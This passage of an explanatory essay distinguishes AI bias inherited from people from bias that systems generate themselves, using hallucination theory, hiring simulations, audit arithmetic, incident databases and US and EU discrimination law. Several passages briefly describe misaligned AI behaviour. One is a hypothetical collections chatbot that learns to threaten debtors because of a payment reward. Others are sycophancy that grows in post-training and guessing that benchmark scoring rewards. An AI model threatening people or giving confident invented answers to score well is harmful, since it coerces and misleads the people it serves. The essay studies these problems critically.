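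Models may also favour algorithms over people when choosing which to rely on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they were shown both track records and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, even where the experts had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this, so an assistant built on one might choose a program's prediction over a doctor's more accurate one.

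When AI models favour machine-written text, the people most directly harmed are those who write for themselves. If two equally good plumbers advertise through a shopping assistant, the one who had a chatbot write his advertisement may get most of the work. Laurito and colleagues suggest that people without AI help could lose out in this way when models choose products or academic papers. The other plumber could use a chatbot too, but to be treated equally he would have to pay for one, or at least give up writing in his own voice.

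### Invented facts

A chatbot asked for an obscure person's birthday may confidently give a wrong date. The error is inherited if it came from a web page in the training data. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the data were true.

Kalai and colleagues' proof connects writing to an easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do this task crudely by accepting answers to which it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. If it often misjudges answers this way, it must be giving too much probability to false ones, and it will sometimes produce them. They show that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of misjudgement, subject to some correction terms. Models seldom make spelling mistakes because valid spellings follow learnable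 patterns, but they cannot work out a birthday they haven't memorised because birthdays follow no such pattern.

Facts that appear exactly once in the data could easily have been missing altogether, so their share is a good estimate of how many similar facts are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large set of biographies appeared only once, Kalai and colleagues would expect a base model trained on it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

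That estimate applies to a model that answers. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would predict text very badly, and predicting text is what pretraining rewards. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but many tests of AI give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

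People chose those scoring rules, so fabrication has a human cause in the broad sense. But a rule that rewards guessing doesn't specify any particular birth date. The model generated the false date because it was plausible, rather than copying it from an error in the data.

The 20% figure is illustrative, not a measured rate for any assistant. Current assistants can often look a fact up or decline to answer. Fabrication can also be rare when the model is given the facts. Rickman, for example, found hardly any invented medical terms in the care summaries. Models may more often invent reasons, such as the imaginary differences between résumés that Castleman and colleagues reported.

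A false statement can harm the person who relies on it, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose, or the person it describes, such as a teacher whom a chatbot wrongly links to a crime. The person described may never have used a chatbot. The argument about rare facts also implies that these harms will fall unevenly. A film star's biography appears on thousands of pages, so a model can memorise it, while a village doctor's may appear on one page or none. If web pages rarely mention the members of some group, a model inherits that shortage of text and will tend to invent more about them, even though nobody wrote anything false or hostile.

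## How inherited and system-generated harms compare

Many people assume that a biased model simply reflects the people behind it. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, starts from the concern that models share many of their creators' gender biases. The underlying argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models learn from human material.
2. A learner's biases come from what it learns.
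3. So a model's biases are human biases.

Both premises are often true, but each has exceptions. Pretraining uses mostly human text, but later stages increasingly use other models' answers, and reinforcement learning can reward outcomes instead of raters' opinions. Suppose a chatbot collects overdue phone bills and earns a reward for each payment. It might learn that people who write in short sentences pay faster when it mentions court, and start threatening them. Nobody wrote that these people deserve threats, and no rater approved the threats. The chatbot learned from human behaviour, but the payments contained no prejudice for it to copy.

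The second premise fails when a learner goes beyond its material. A toddler who says "goed" learned English from adults who never say it. She found a real pattern and applied it too widely, much as Gemini did with the rule that pictures of people should vary. Amplification is a partial exception, because the model inherits the direction of the bias but adds to its strength. In the Toma City hiring game, the models did not inherit even the direction, because nobody had held an opinion about Tufas or Aimas.

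People choose a system's objective and deployment, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for the bias it generates, even though that bias isn't a copy of their own. In the hiring game, the researchers decided to reward only successful hires, and most of the segregation disappeared when they also rewarded variety. An employer who gives an AI agent a memory and lets it pick staff makes a similar choice.

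Studying the people who supplied the data can reveal which group an inherited bias will disadvantage, but if the system generated the bias itself, studying them may reveal only that some group could be disadvantaged.

### Tests of origin

Removing every real group from a task can show where a bias came from. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) tested this in a simulated workplace run by language models. When workers had names and short descriptions, the models rated them very differently for jobs, although the descriptions mentioned no relevant skills. For example, Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist. Identifying the workers only by number removed these associations, but new stereotypes formed as the simulation went on.

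Repeating the simulation showed that these new stereotypes were not inherited. They were clear within a single run but disappeared when the researchers combined all the runs, because different workers benefited each time.

Repeated runs can also show how much of a bias is shared. Suppose four runs produce gaps against one group of 40, 20, 40 and 20 points. The average gap is 30 points, and each run is 10 points away from it. Squaring the gaps before averaging them splits the total into two parts:

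average squared gap = (average gap)² + variance between runs

1,000 = 900 + 100

So 90% of the total is common to all runs. If the gaps were instead 30, −30, 30 and −30, the average would be 0 and all of the total would come from differences between runs. Some of the variance always comes from chance, and researchers can estimate how much by simulating random choices.

The part of a bias that recurs across runs may not be inherited from people. In the letter-matching game, populations of one model favoured the same letters in run after run, though no person had taught them to. Repeated runs can therefore show that a bias is not purely inherited more easily than they can show that it is.

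Changing the training data or the raters gives better evidence of cause. If two copies of a model differ only in who rated their answers, and only one copy is biased, the ratings must have caused the bias. Few groups can afford to do this for a large model, though experiments that swap instruction data and preference labels have worked on small ones.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version takes far fewer resources. The comparison shows when a bias appeared but not necessarily why, because a bias added in post-training could come from raters, another model's answers or the training method itself. A bias in the base model might not come from people either, if its pretraining data included text from earlier assistants.

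### Hard cases

Sycophancy has more than one origin. It increases during post-training in most models that researchers have compared with their base versions, and *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) attributes it to the training that makes models socially acceptable. If raters reward agreement, the chatbot inherits their preference. But Olmo 3 became more sycophantic by picking up another model's habits, which that model may have learned from human raters.

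Conversations between models can strengthen an inherited bias. In the simulated group chats of *Social Simulations*, each model responded to messages that were already agreeable, and the average tone became more positive as the group grew. The models may have inherited their agreeableness from raters who preferred polite answers to rude ones, but those raters did not ask for the increase in larger groups, which came from feedback between the models.

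Over-correction is harder to test because it usually involves real groups that both the model and its developers have learned a lot about. A researcher could instead use invented groups, training a model to vary the groups in its stories and then asking for a story about a royal guard that admits only Tufas. If the model adds Aimas and Rekus anyway, it has applied the rule too widely, since there was no old prejudice against Aimas to correct. If it makes this mistake only with real groups, the more likely cause is human attitudes or the developers' examples.

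When models train on other models' output, the origin of a bias is hard to trace. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) warns that later models will probably train on today's generated text and so preserve its biases. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, adds that models repeatedly trained on generated material tend to lose uncommon cases, including people from under-represented groups. Xiang cites an analysis in which women were 3% of the judges in generated images, compared with 34% of real American judges, and suggests that female judges could almost vanish after several rounds of such training.

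Suppose women are 30% of the judges in a set of photographs. An image generator trained on these photographs draws women as 15% of judges, and a second generator, trained only on the first one's pictures, also draws 15%. Compared with an even split, the second generator underrepresents women by 35 percentage points, of which 20 come from the photographs and 15 from the first generator. The second generator inherited all of this bias from its training data, but only the 20 points from the photographs came from people. Someone who examined only its training set would miss that difference and call the whole bias inherited.

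### When the bias forms

Inherited bias is usually more consistent across customers than system-generated bias, but the difference depends on when the system-generated bias forms. A developer trains a model once and sells access to many customers, who all receive any bias that formed in training. A bias that forms later, from one customer's records, can be different for every customer.

| | Inherited | System-generated in training | System-generated in use |
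|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-3.5's preference for White names | Choosing whichever applicant comes second | Refusing Aima doctors after one failed |
| Who loses | Often people who already face prejudice | Often people with no group in common | Possibly a different group at each employer |
| Same result across employers | Usually, if they use the same model | Usually, if they use the same model | Not necessarily |
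| Test before release | Can find it | Can find it if testers think to look | Cannot find a bias that doesn't exist yet |
| Remedy | Change the data, ratings or instructions | Change the training, or run comparisons in both orders | Reward variety, review the agent's memory and keep testing |

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably fix any of these harms. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions reduced hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail. It also cites a simulation of credit scoring in which several AI agents produced a bias that could not be traced to any one of them. A bank could miss such a bias if it tested each agent separately.

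### A hundred employers

Suppose 100 employers each receive 400 equally qualified applications, 100 from each of four groups. Every employer's system offers interviews to 60% of the applicants from three groups but only 30% of those from the fourth.

In one version of the example, each system has locked on to a random group after some early bad luck. Each group is then the unlucky one at about 25 employers, so its overall interview rate is:

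(25 × 30% + 75 × 60%) / 100 = 52.5%

All four groups have about the same rate, and there is no average gap. Yet every employer is treating some group unfairly.

In the other version, all the systems share one inherited bias, so the same group loses interviews at every employer. Its overall rate is 30%, compared with 60% for the others. Both versions have 30 lost interviews at each employer and 3,000 in total. Each group loses about 750 of them when the groups are random, but one group loses all 3,000 when the bias is shared.

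The shared bias is also harder to escape. If applicants pick ten employers at random and the employers' decisions are otherwise independent, all ten reject about one applicant in 1,700 with random groups (0.475¹⁰). With the shared bias, all ten reject one in 35 applicants from the disfavoured group (0.7¹⁰) and only about one in 9,500 from the others (0.4¹⁰). But random groups only help applicants who can try several employers, so someone in a town with one big employer doesn't benefit.

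Whether an audit finds these biases depends on what it compares:

| Audit | Random group at each employer | Same group everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before sale | Finds nothing | Finds the bias |
| Pool all employers' decisions | Finds nothing | Finds the bias |
| Check each employer separately | Finds 100 unfair employers | Finds 100 unfair employers |
| Compare which group loses at each employer | Shows that the groups differ | Shows that the group is the same |

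Pooled audits, which New York City allows, are therefore the wrong method for finding random biases. Checking employers separately works in this example because each one receives 400 applications. A firm that interviews a dozen people a year makes too few decisions for a statistical test. It could instead test a copy of its hiring agent, including the agent's notes on earlier hires, on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

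Real employers probably fall between the two versions. Bone and colleagues note that discrimination by human recruiters varied greatly from firm to firm, while widespread use of language models could introduce the same biases across the whole labour market. They cite recent surveys in which 62% of British companies said they used AI for hiring. Replacing many different recruiters with a few models would move hiring towards the shared version. Giving each employer's agent its own memory could add random biases to the shared ones.

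### Which kind does more harm

No one appears to have measured how much harm each kind of bias does in the real world. That would require records and agent memories from many employers that use the same model, along with enough information about applicants to compare people with similar qualifications.

In the hiring game, models segregated the invented groups about as much as groups with real racial labels, so a bias that forms during use can be as strong as an inherited one, at least in a game. This comparison is very rough because the two versions used different models and jobs, and neither measured what anyone lost.

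Public collections of AI risks record causes but divide them differently. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It labels each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts a risk under "AI" if it is due to a decision or action by an AI system. That covers both a chatbot that rejects women because it copied old hiring records and one that rejects Aimas because of early bad luck. The timing label doesn't separate them either, because it records when the risk occurs, and most biased decisions occur after deployment even if the bias formed in pretraining.

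The labels also reflect how the original documents described each risk. In an earlier edition with 65 documents, the team attributed 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and 15% to people, and labelled 80% unintentional. These percentages describe what experts write about discrimination, so they don't measure how much of it models inherit from people.

### Reports are not rates

Incident databases come closer to measuring harm because they collect events that have reportedly happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor based on news articles that lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards (OECD, 2025). The second figure is more than ten times the first, so a list's size depends on how its makers compile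 it.

Atherton warns against treating clusters of incidents as measures of how often harm occurs. Many of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo because Atherton had worked backwards through local news there. Only five of the 148 were in the category for employment, pricing and profiling, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation.

Fraud victims usually discover the fraud, but rejected job applicants seldom learn why software rejected them. Suppose a biased hiring system wrongly rejects 10,000 people and one in 5,000 of them files a public report, while a fake video defrauds 200 people and one in ten of them files one. A database of these reports would gain two about hiring and 20 about the video, even though the hiring system harmed 50 times as many people. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would also need to know how many people each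 system had dealt with.

Random biases are probably even less visible than inherited ones. Members of a group that loses out everywhere can compare experiences and complain together, but when a different group loses out at each employer, the complaints look unrelated.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause and harm. It acknowledges that voluntary reporting biases the sample. An older version, the *AI Incident Tracker*, labelled 51% of incidents intentional and only 2% pre-deployment. The Initiative also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of the incidents. More fake videos would shrink discrimination's share of the total even if the amount of discrimination had not changed.

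Language models classify the incidents in the database, using categories that even people find difficult to apply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check in which two human experts classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the experts' final classifications at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other. Better classification would make the database easier to search but would not add unreported incidents.

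### What the law asks about

A biased hiring system harms a rejected applicant just as much whether it inherited the bias from people or generated it. American discrimination law has no separate rules for the two kinds of bias. Xiang describes the law's two main approaches as "disparate treatment", which means intentional discrimination, and "disparate impact", which means that an apparently neutral practice leads to very unequal outcomes. An employer may be able to justify such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need and that no fairer alternative exists.

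Rules on intent work best when somebody deliberately programmed the discrimination. The company iTutorGroup settled a federal lawsuit alleging that it had set its software to reject older applicants automatically. One applicant submitted two applications, identical except for the date of birth, and got an interview only with the more recent birth date. Few inherited or system-generated biases involve a deliberate decision to discriminate. The developer may have wanted to prevent the bias, and the employer may not know about it.

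Rules on unequal outcomes can cover both inherited and system-generated harms, since nobody has to prove where the bias came from. All 100 employers in the example could face a claim in either version. But the rules protect only certain groups, so a system that rejects people for applying on a Tuesday, or for an unusual page layout, may not break any discrimination law unless doing so disadvantages a protected group.

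Legal protection against representational harm is much weaker. Xiang explains that such harm is generally not grounds for a lawsuit in the United States unless it leads to something like a lost job. An image generator that produces mostly stereotypically Muslim-looking men for the word "terrorist" would probably not break any discrimination law. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that existing doctrines fit such cases badly because they require a neutral standard for comparison and an identifiable practice that caused the disparity.

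Erasure may be the hardest case. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) points out that it can take the form of showing a group with the symbols of another, usually dominant, culture. For example, an image generator might draw a Sami wedding with a white dress and a tiered cake. No single picture has to be insulting, and it is unclear who could sue.

Free speech adds a further difficulty, since some American scholars regard a model's output as its developer's speech. That argument seems weaker for system-generated bias, which reflects no view the developer held. But users may have a right to receive the output, whatever its origin.

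### Where the rules stand

The US government has largely stopped enforcing rules on unequal outcomes, known as disparate-impact rules. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give this enforcement low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, closed all its pending disparate-impact cases that September. The National Law Review found that the EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools had disappeared from its website.

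Several departments have also repealed their disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The National Law Review lists Justice, Interior and Transportation among them, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds the Department of Labor, which acted on July 1, 2026.

In June 2026, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It argued that they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. As Manatt's *DOJ* summarises the opinion, unequal outcomes should count as evidence of hidden intent, not as violations in themselves.

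The department's worry has some basis, since pressure to equalise results could encourage over-correction. Many recent models favour Black or female applicants when qualifications are equal, though nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this. But if outcomes counted only as evidence of intent, many victims of both kinds of bias would have no claim.

The opinion would also presume that an employer's selection methods are related to the job. This could especially protect system-generated bias, because the choices of an agent that learned from the performance of its own hires seem job-related, even if it is generalising from one failure.

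Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out that the opinion is not law and does not bind federal courts. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and workers can still sue. Former leaders of the EEOC call this protection "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated decisions. Epstein Becker Green names eight states, including California, Illinois and New York, that have kept or expanded their own rules on unequal outcomes.

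EU law also covers both direct discrimination and neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes this law as a patchwork of directives for particular areas, such as employment and the sale of goods and services. Xiang notes that some European scholars think direct-discrimination claims against AI developers may be possible, whereas American analysis has focused on disparate impact.

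European data protection law gives people access to information held about them and lets regulators conduct audits, which could help uncover bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that this law cannot remain a cure-all for discrimination by AI. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, but the duties do not apply until December 2027.

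### Who could have prevented it

Origin matters more for blame, because it affects who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Developers choose the training data and the raters' instructions, and they can test for familiar prejudices before release. An employer can run such tests too, but cannot retrain a commercial model. If a bias instead forms from one employer's hiring records, the developer may never see it, but the employer can check the records.

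A company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which group would suffer. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered can foresee that somebody might fall in, even without knowing who. An employer who lets an agent learn from a handful of hires can likewise foresee that some group might suffer, at least now that researchers have reported the risk.

Xiang objects that in American employment cases the employer is liable, while the developer of a general-purpose model has little direct incentive to prevent the harm. The objection is strong for inherited bias but weaker for bias that comes from the employer's own records. A fair rule would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm.

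Colorado has adopted something close to this. Under its new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers and the companies that use their systems can each be liable for discrimination according to their relative fault. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the law voids contract terms that would shield either side from liability for its own violations. But the law also removed an earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It therefore relies more on people discovering that a system has harmed them, which is especially hard when a different group is disadvantaged at each employer.
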